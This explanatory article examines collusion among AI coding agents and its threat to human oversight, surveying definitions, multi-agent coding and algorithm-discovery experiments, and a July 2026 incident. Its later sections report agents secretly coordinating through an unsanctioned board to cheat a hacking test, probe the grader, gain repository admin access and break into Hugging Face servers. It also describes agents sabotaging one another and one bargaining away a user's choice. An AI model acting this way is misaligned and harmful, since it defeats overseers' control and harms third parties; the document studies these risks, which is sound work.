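# Collusion between AI systems to write or combine code, and what it means for human oversight

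## What it means for AI systems to collude over code

Collusion between AI systems is cooperation that the people responsible for them did not intend and would not accept. It can easily arise in software work, because AI systems now change the same programs at the same time, review one another's changes and leave notes for one another in the files, and their owners mostly want them to. The skills a group of AI systems needs to finish a large program together are much the same as those it would need to work around the person who ordered the program.

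### Agents and the code they share

The core of an AI system is a model, a computer program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Today's leading models are neural networks, and what they do depends on their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Weights differ from source code, the written instructions that a programmer can read line by line.

A model alone only produces output. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding program carries it out with a tool, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. They call the program that runs the loop the harness, and the extra software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. An agent's transcript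 is the record of its actions and their results, along with its written reasoning if the operator keeps it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent does, with little or no human oversight.

Developers can run many copies of one set of weights at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Copying a model costs much less than training it, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Instances of the same model have identical weights, but each has its own instructions and history of what it has read and done.

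Programmers keep a program in a repository, a shared store that holds the files and the history of every change. A programmer makes changes on a branch (a separate line of work), then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. If a reviewer approves the proposal and the automatic tests pass, somebody merges it. Coding agents can now open, test and submit pull requests without waiting for a person, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026).

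Suppose the owner of an online shop assigns two agents to the program that takes orders. Agent A has to add discount codes and agent B gift cards, and both changes touch the file that computes the final price. B leaves a note about which lines it will change, A works around them, both pull requests merge, and the price comes out right. The agents are cooperating, because each adjusts its work to the other's and both benefit.

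Now suppose the owner also has each agent review the other's pull requests, and scores each agent by how many of its own changes get merged. A's discount code sometimes charges a customer twice. B notices the fault but approves the change anyway, and A does the same for a fault in B's gift card code. The repository and the habit of leaving notes haven't changed, but most people would now call the agents' behavior collusion.

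### Harm, disapproval and secrecy

Saying exactly what changed is harder than it looks. One candidate is harm to a third party, and Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave that idea a mathematical form in 2023. Their setting is a game in which several players act over time, each seeing only part of the situation, and each player has a utility U, a number for how well things go for that player. Take a group of colluders C with at least two members and a separate group of victims V with at least one. A joint way of playing, π′, is weakly collusive relative to another, π, if

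Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V, and Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

The shop fits the formula well. Suppose each agent submits one sound change and one faulty one, and scores a point for each of its changes that is approved. If both review honestly, each scores 1 and the owner gets two working features. If both approve everything, each scores 2 and the owner gets two faults along with the features. Both agents gain and the owner loses, so the arrangement is weakly collusive. It is also strongly collusive, because an agent's score depends on how the other agent reviews, so neither can raise its own score by reviewing differently, whether or not the pair is honest.

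But small changes to the story cause problems for the formula. If A and B honestly build such a good shop that a rival loses customers, both agents gain and the rival loses, so the formula counts ordinary competition as collusion once the rival is included among the players. If B reports A's fault instead of approving it, and the owner rewards B, then B and the owner gain while A loses, so the formula counts them as colluding against A. Something can also plainly go wrong without causing harm. If an owner gives both agents the same task to compare two independent answers, and the agents secretly share a draft, the owner loses the comparison even if the draft is excellent. Calling that loss a harm would make "harm" mean little more than "what the owner did not want".

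Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to the formula on other grounds. It needs a utility for every agent, and it is not clear that language models have consistent ones. It also leaves out communication, without which, in their view, agents are merely coordinating. Their own test requires that the members of a group of two or more have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and that harmful actions by all of them accompany that communication. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the actions, but checking this means rerunning events without a message, which an investigator often cannot do. They define harm as whatever outside parties, such as the platform's operator, judge to be harmful. That seems sensible, but it means the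 harm test depends largely on whether those parties disapprove of the actions.

Other work builds disapproval into the definition. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, describes it as "undesired cooperation". *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, defines collusion more exactly as a coalition of at least two agents coordinating to pursue an objective that the designer cannot see and that differs from the one the designer gave the system.

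The disapproval test sorts the shop cases correctly, since no sensible owner would accept the mutual approval of faults or the shared draft, but none would mind outselling a rival or hearing about a bug. However, the test relies on facts about people rather than about the agents, so the same exchange of notes can be cooperation under one owner and collusion under another. Often the owner has never considered the case, and we can only guess what they would accept. If A works for the shop and B for its payment supplier, the two people in charge may disagree. And if a dishonest owner orders both agents to overcharge customers, the test doesn't count this as collusion, only as the owner's misuse of the agents. That result is tolerable for questions of oversight, which concern whether the people in charge can still direct and correct their systems, though whether those people are honest is a separate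 problem that also matters a great deal.

A definition of collusion that requires secrecy would leave out too much. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Everyday usage does include secrecy, and so does *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. It is more useful to reserve the term "secret collusion" for cases where the agents also hide their communication from overseers, the people (or tools acting for them) who check what AI systems do and can stop them.

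Agents do not need a private channel to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A shared code repository is similar to those listings, because each agent can see the others' file names, comments and merged changes.

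### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Collusion is one of three ways a group of AI agents can fail, according to Hammond and colleagues. It occurs when agents cooperate although people do not want them to. The other two are failures to cooperate when people want cooperation. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents have different but overlapping objectives, and it covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another.

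All three occur among coding and trading agents, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that Anthropic's study alone has examples of each. In that study's example of miscoordination, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name. *CooperBench* (2026) records a less visible case, in which one agent added functions to a module while another rewrote the surrounding class. The merge reported no conflicts, but the added functions disappeared, and the program failed when it tried to load one of them.

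In one example of conflict between agents, Anthropic told three instances of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Many runs ended with one agent locking the other two out, though in other runs the agents worked out what had happened, apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human.

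In several runs the agents settled the dispute themselves. They agreed to hold a performance contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up their claim to the program. In one run the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but would probably favour Rust. This is an impressive way to resolve a conflict, but it is uncomfortably close to collusion for a user who had asked for the Go version and whose agent bargained it away without asking. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sees a similar tension more generally, because agents that readily take on a group's goals are easier to coordinate but also make large-scale collusion more likely.

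In economics, collusion usually means cooperation between rivals, but the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues also includes agents that were never rivals and simply share an aim that people would reject. Instances of one model working for one owner have no rivalry to overcome. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse because they come from the agents' aims rather than from a lack of skill.

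### Four ways of combining work

Talk of AI systems "combining code" runs together four activities, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

AI systems routinely write programs together, and the problems that researchers report are mostly those of any busy team. *Before the Pull Request* (2026), for example, describes agents that pick the same task or repeat a fix a teammate has already delivered. It offers a system of shared task records, stored with the code, to prevent this duplication.

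Agents can also pool discoveries and end up with a method or algorithm that none of them had at the start. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This is only modest evidence of pooling, because the agents did not depend directly on one another's findings. They also did about as well per unit of computation as agents working alone, in the parts of the code that both searched. The July 2026 agents are stronger evidence, because within hours they found a general way to cheat on their test. This kind of knowledge can spread through any channel that carries text, so restricting who may edit which files does little to contain it.

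Agreeing through code is still mostly theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move, each can make its cooperation depend on what it finds there. *Proof of Collusion* stresses that the two programs need not share a design or a goal. This result is hard to apply to present-day agents because a neural network's behaviour is determined by its weights, not by readable text that another agent could check for a commitment to cooperate. The contest between the language-translating agents was a real agreement, but they made it in plain English.

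Merging into one system is also theoretical. Two AI systems would build a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. This differs from merging a pull request, which combines code changes into one program but leaves the two agents separate.

### Why oversight is at stake

People cannot read everything that a large group of agents writes, so they ask other AI systems to check it, as the shop owner did by making B the reviewer of A. More ambitious safety proposals also use one AI system to check another. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too long or difficult to judge unaided, and in adversarial training, one system searches for inputs that make another misbehave. Hammond and colleagues point out that such methods rely on the AI systems not cooperating with each other, and may not be enough if the systems can learn to collude secretly.

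How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers act independently. Suppose that each of two reviewing agents misses one faulty change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same faulty change one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both miss it one time in ten. If both side with the author, every faulty change gets through, and the owner sees two approvals on each.

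Reviewers can lose their independence without colluding. Instances of one model tend to make the same choices, as the 18 identical branch names showed, and they may overlook the same fault for the same reason. An owner could not tell from the approvals alone whether the agents shared a blind spot or had colluded. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. That should help with shared blind spots, but it is less clear that it would help with deliberate agreement, which does not require the models to be alike if the theory of programs that read each other's code is right.

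There is little evidence yet on whether agents report one another outside experiments. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of no sign that any agent in the July incident had tried to report or stop the others. This may partly be a selection effect, since an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

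## How AI agents write software and find algorithms together

Agents that build a program together work much as human programmers do. They divide the work, write their parts in separate copies of the files, propose changes, resolve conflicting changes, and merge. They now do this on a large scale. *Before the Pull Request* cites a data set of over 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents wrote across 61,000 repositories. Colluding agents would have to go through the same steps, so permitted teamwork gives a rough idea of what they could manage. The comparison is inexact because a permitted team gets its repository, tests and instructions from its owner, while colluding agents might have to improvise.

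### From a task list to a working program

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of the model Claude Opus 4.6 work on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. No agent was in charge, and the agents could not send each other messages.

An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that manages the repository, forced the second to pick another. The agent then worked in its own copy of the repository, pulled in the changes other agents had merged in the meantime, resolved any conflicts, sent its changes to the shared version and deleted its claim. A new session then started with no memory of the last one and had to learn the state of the project from notes in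 the files. Each agent merged its own work without a separate approval step, and Carlini relied on automatic tests to catch mistakes.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a working version of Linux. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him as saying it looks like "a competent textbook implementation".

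While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They did no better than a single agent until Carlini found a way to divide the task. He compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and different agents could work on different sets of files.

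*Google Antigravity Built an OS* (Google, 2026) describes a team of agents with a strict hierarchy. From a single prompt, 93 subagents (agents started by another agent to do part of a job) built an operating system that could run the game Doom, at a cost of $916.92. An agent called the Orchestrator split the job into milestones and never wrote code itself. Workers wrote the code, Reviewers checked it, a Critic looked for gaps in the tests, and an Auditor looked for code that passed the tests without doing what it was supposed to do. Once the Orchestrator had started a set number of subagents, it wrote all the information it had into handoff files and started a successor with the same goals and permissions.

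The first successful build finished suspiciously fast, and Google's team found that the agents were copying from the conversations of earlier runs, which the team had forgotten to delete. The earlier agents had not arranged this. Written records allow a long project to continue after a session ends, but they can also let one group of agents help another without anyone intending it.

### Why good parts fail together

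Neither project had a control group. *CooperBench*, which ran controlled tests, reports that agents working together do much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) investigates why by giving two agents separate requests for the same repository. In its simplest example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. Both requests change the same line. One line could satisfy both, but an agent given only one request may write a version that is incompatible with the other.

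Other pairs of requests did not conflict, but the code for each had to connect at a shared interface, where one piece of code passes data to another. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% |
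| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with a message channel | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with a channel and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

A channel by itself helped little. Even the best version, in which the agents announced each planned change and reconciled it before going on, reached only 32% on conflicting requests. According to Mediratta and colleagues, the agents mostly wrote to each other about the right things, but often read the messages too late or not at all. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, because each agent left the merging to the other or because they chose different variable names. Such failures may partly explain why agents collude on prices much more easily than they cooperate on code. Anthropic's simulated sellers only had to agree on a number, whereas two agents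 writing code together have to agree on names, the order of arguments and the structure of the data, and then stick to all of it.

Taking turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost, but hundreds of agents can't each wait for all the others. When the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when it couldn't. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at the task they had been given.

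Some failures are easier to notice than others. When conflicting requests led to a failure even though each agent's half passed its own tests, git almost always reported a clash. With shared interfaces, 53% of the failures merged without warning and then broke because the two halves used different names or data formats. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) also tests for this kind of failure by running hidden tests on changes that merge cleanly as text. A clean merge therefore shows an owner only that the edits did not overlap, not whether either agent understood the other's work.

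In the scripted trials of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), *n* agents rewriting one file at the same time produced *n* − 1 conflicts, since the first change merges and every later one clashes. A tool that warned agents of a collision made no difference because the warning came after the edit, but a planner that scheduled the edits in advance kept conflicts at zero for every team size from 2 to 32. How the planner divides the files also matters. In one comparison from *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), splitting the work file by file raised the cost by 60% without improving the result, while keeping closely connected files together gave better code for less money. Colluding agents would run into the same conflicts, so a large group would probably need one member to act as planner.

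### What extra agents add

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked whether the extra agents are worth their cost. They had agents rebuild whole programs from a description, sometimes with a working copy of the original to compare against. One agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

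The gain was larger on some hard tasks, but much of it had little to do with cooperation. On one of them, a tool for managing database structures, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. It passed 75% alone when given one extra sentence telling it to try out the original program thoroughly before starting. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had mainly been stopping too early when it worked alone, and the team made up for this by checking more.

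Teamwork looks far better than this in the headline result of Anthropic's flaw search. The 45 agents with a shared forum, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

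The totals are hard to compare because the budgets differ so much. The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. Another difference is that the independent agents were told to search each project's core directories, whereas the team could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. In the core directories, the team would therefore have found perhaps 32 flaws on the same budget, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in those directories, which seems fair because 21 flaws is a small sample.

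Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find may well explain most of its success, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to outperform uncoordinated search. That may be right, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the forum from the effect of choosing where to look.

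### How much code agents share

Writing a large program together is harder than finding flaws together, because the program's parts depend on one another, while flaws can be found one at a time. To test this kind of teamwork, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that could be played in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of team roles, and gave others a chief executive agent to assign work. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad, but the models differed greatly in how they worked together.

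Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged, and also how much code they shared. If an agent wrote a fraction *p* of a file, its code sharing on that file is 1 − *p*, the part that others wrote. The agent's overall score is the average over its files, with each file weighted by *p*:

score = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

If an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 20 lines of another, its sharing is 0.1 on the first and 0.8 on the second. Its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23. This is lower than the plain average of 0.45 because the file that the agent mostly wrote itself has more weight. An agent that wrote the whole first file and none of the second would score 0, and one that wrote 10 lines of each would score 0.9.

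In groups of 80, agents running the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files and got in each other's way. They opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, often abandoning a change once it conflicted with another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but they did so by hardly working together, with the median agent keeping almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged most of its changes while sharing a relatively large amount of code, although sharing was low for every model.

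A low score can reflect good planning, since it often makes sense for agents to keep to separate files. The score also counts lines, so it doesn't reflect how closely two agents' work is connected when their files constantly call each other. The merge rate can also mislead, because it would be high for a group that approved everything, like the two agents in the online shop. Still, the change from one generation to the next was large and the effect of the instructions was small. This fits the prediction in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that multi-agent systems will not keep relying on elaborate prompts. If developers do train cooperation into the models, an owner will not be able to remove it by editing a prompt.

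### One algorithm from many models

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a group of models can develop a new one without any of them designing it. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

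The system keeps its candidate programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration, then prompts a model with these programs and their scores to propose a change. It applies the change, runs and scores the new program, and stores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster of the two models used, produced most of the ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed fewer but better ones.

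One result was a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also worked on over 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%.

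Flash and Pro built on each other's work without needing to communicate or be told about each other, because each received scored programs that the other might have written. A shared store of programs and a way to score them are therefore enough for a group of models to accumulate a method, and the same loop would improve a method for cheating just as readily if cheating raised the score. The technique has also spread beyond one laboratory. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available to Google's cloud customers.

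AlphaEvolve works only on problems that code can score, and an unfinished proof is hard to score. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a different loop in its mathematics agent Aletheia. One component writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and the agent revises it or reports that it failed. The verifier is also a language model, so the method depends on it catching errors that the writer misses, as when two agents review each other's code. Researchers can avoid relying on the verifier by translating the finished proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. People then only have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted.

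By late 2026 Google had a team of agents, called Cogentic, producing research-level algorithms and proofs on Gemini 4. On November 25 Google posted six of its papers, written with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. One result was a faster provable method for factoring a whole number *N* into primes. Mathematicians describe the running time of such methods by a number *a*, where the time grows roughly as

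exp(*c* · (ln *N*)^*a* · (ln ln *N*)^(1−*a*))

for some constant *c*, and a smaller *a* means slower growth. The best proved value had been 1/2 since 1992, and Cogentic brought it down to 1/3. This is an advance in theory and does not threaten the encryption in use today.

A week later Google DeepMind posted two papers on number systems in which factorisation into primes can fail to be unique. If √−5 is included, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly uniqueness fails, and its 5-torsion subgroup contains the elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. Cogentic proved that the average size of this subgroup across the imaginary quadratic fields, the family that includes this example, is exactly 2, as Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra had predicted in the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic and also used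 Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Google DeepMind states that Lean verified the main theorems of both papers.

Code from such teams also ends up in software that other people use. Google (2026) reported in August that its agent teams had contributed to open-source libraries, including a change to ParlayHash that doubled the speed of insertions and cut memory use by a quarter. It is unclear how much of all this comes from teamwork and how much from Gemini itself. The coding experiments by Lyu and colleagues give a reason not to credit the team with most of it unless the team has been compared with one agent on the same budget.

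## The OpenAI agents that built shared tools without permission in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up a channel, divided the work, exchanged software and made rules about who could change what, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. People had given the compiler agents and Google's teams a place to keep their code, a way to test it and a common goal, but the OpenAI agents arranged most of this themselves. Most of their effort went into cheating on a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

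Three outside investigators studied the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report the same day, summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### How isolated agents found one another

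The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular vulnerability is useful to an attacker. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI's technical report.

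The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could all install software from the same internal package repository, a store of ready-made components. On the evening of 8 July, one agent, convinced its task was impossible, realised it could leave messages there for the others and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one newcomer reasoned. Another message board, started about five hours earlier, never became as popular.

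About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The research model was similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

The agents probably found the board easier to use because they ran on the same weights. The founder's request was a short string of abbreviations that most outsiders would not have understood, but agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. Greenblatt and the other investigators suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because similar models were working on similar tasks.

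### Notes, assignments and files

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The compiler agents had also relied on notes, but a person had set up their project.

The newcomer soon began delegating work and became the board's most prominent coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

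Still, the coordinator did not control the other agents as Google's Orchestrator did. It sent perhaps 20% of the board's assignments on 9 July, and its share fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active. Agents could ignore assignments, and many chose their own projects. This led to duplicated work, and the coordinator's reasoning mentioned "too many duplicate efforts".

Besides talking, the agents exchanged software. Messages had to be short, so the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and many had scripts for sending and reassembling them. Greenblatt and the other investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. Most were compressed archives, but 213 were Python source files and 189 were JavaScript. There was probably more code, since archives can contain source code too. The investigators ran or read only a small number of the files, so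 it is hard to judge the software's quality.

As the board grew, its main list became unwieldy. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox to keep its replies separate, but no other agents used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own and asked other agents to reply there. Others copied the practice, and the investigators counted more than 19,000 messages using mailboxes sent by the end of 13 July. The agents had no style guide, so a convention spread only if other agents came across it and found it useful.

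### HOLD, VETO and signed messages

Agents that shared files also needed a way to stop one another. They adopted HOLD for a request to leave something alone, VETO for an objection to a plan, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a file or project.

The rules sometimes worked well. One team had built a modified version of a program and kept it in a shared location where only its owner, agent B, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D tested its own copy but hesitated to upload it, because restoring the file meant breaking the rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, then announced a countdown during which others could veto the upload. None did, so D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and resumed responsibility for the file. The agents worked together better than many of the pairs in the coding experiments by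 Mediratta and colleagues, even though those pairs had permission to cooperate.

At other times the rules had little practical effect. An agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then took their silence as consent. Another found that its files had been overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that a group of agents was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

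Another problem was that anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. An important coordinator then introduced cryptographic signatures. An agent published a public key and signed its messages with a secret private key, so others could check that the same agent had written them all. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

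The signatures showed that two messages had the same author, but not that the author had any right to give orders. One agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Within hours of the board's start, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended vulnerability. An agent that had already seen its flag by other means considered itself "poisoned" because it expected the grader to notice and fail it.

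The agents therefore started several large projects to get past this grader or learn how it worked. Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it was poisoned anyway, so it had nothing to lose, and that the result could "save hundreds". The agent had promised to help and then tried to delay, but its reasoning suggests that it eventually went ahead with the experiment.

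In another case, an agent reported that its sandbox had unexpectedly reset. Other agents asked whether they could cause a reset deliberately, and one agreed to try but never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Greenblatt and the other investigators describe agents reasoning that an action would help their peers but not themselves, but the agents that volunteered for these apparent sacrifices often had little to lose. Many had nearly used up their budgets or believed that they had already failed. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment, but only after noting that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that proposed one of the riskiest experiments withdrew from it minutes before submitting, because it thought the danger to its own score outweighed the benefit to others.

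### What the group achieved

A single agent probably could not have obtained some of the results. The clearest example involves the grader, which runs only after an agent has submitted its answer and stopped, so the agent can never learn what happened. With a board, an agent could arrange for information about the grading to reach other agents after its own run ended. After many failed attempts, one volunteer, helped by about half a dozen agents, obtained the beginning of the command that started the grader. Later agents used this in their own experiments.

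The group also rebuilt many of the impossible target programs so that the intended vulnerability worked. It maintained shared tools for reaching the internet and eventually gained administrator access to the package repository.

The group's attempts to understand the resets were more uneven. After a few resets, one agent announced that they followed a schedule and told a team to prepare for the next one. Others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong. Another agent then built a system that automatically posted regular status reports, so that the group could tell from a gap when a reset had occurred.

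The investigators judge that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of these milestones alone. That seems right for the grader experiments, which needed somebody to receive the information afterwards. It is less certain for the rebuilt programs and shared tools, because nobody compared the results with those of a single agent given the same total budget. The investigators find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

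By the end of 13 July, the group had not found a general way past the grader. It could not replace the original programs with its rebuilt ones or cause a reset on purpose. The project also rested on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI's version of the test checked how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI concludes that the work did not improve the agents' scores.

The formula by Foxabbott and colleagues counts an arrangement as collusion only if every colluder gains. If an agent's utility is its score, none of these agents gained and some lost, so the formula would not count their arrangement as collusion. Yet they cooperated in a way that OpenAI had not intended and would not have accepted.

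The attack on Hugging Face was the group's largest joint project. On 10 July an agent found working account credentials that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of others abandoned their projects to take part. They specialised in different parts of the attack, and a few agents assigned the work. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

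The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They did not find what they needed to fool the grader. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Leftover records had also helped the agents that built Google's operating system.

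### Why they joined, and who refused

To find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
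| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

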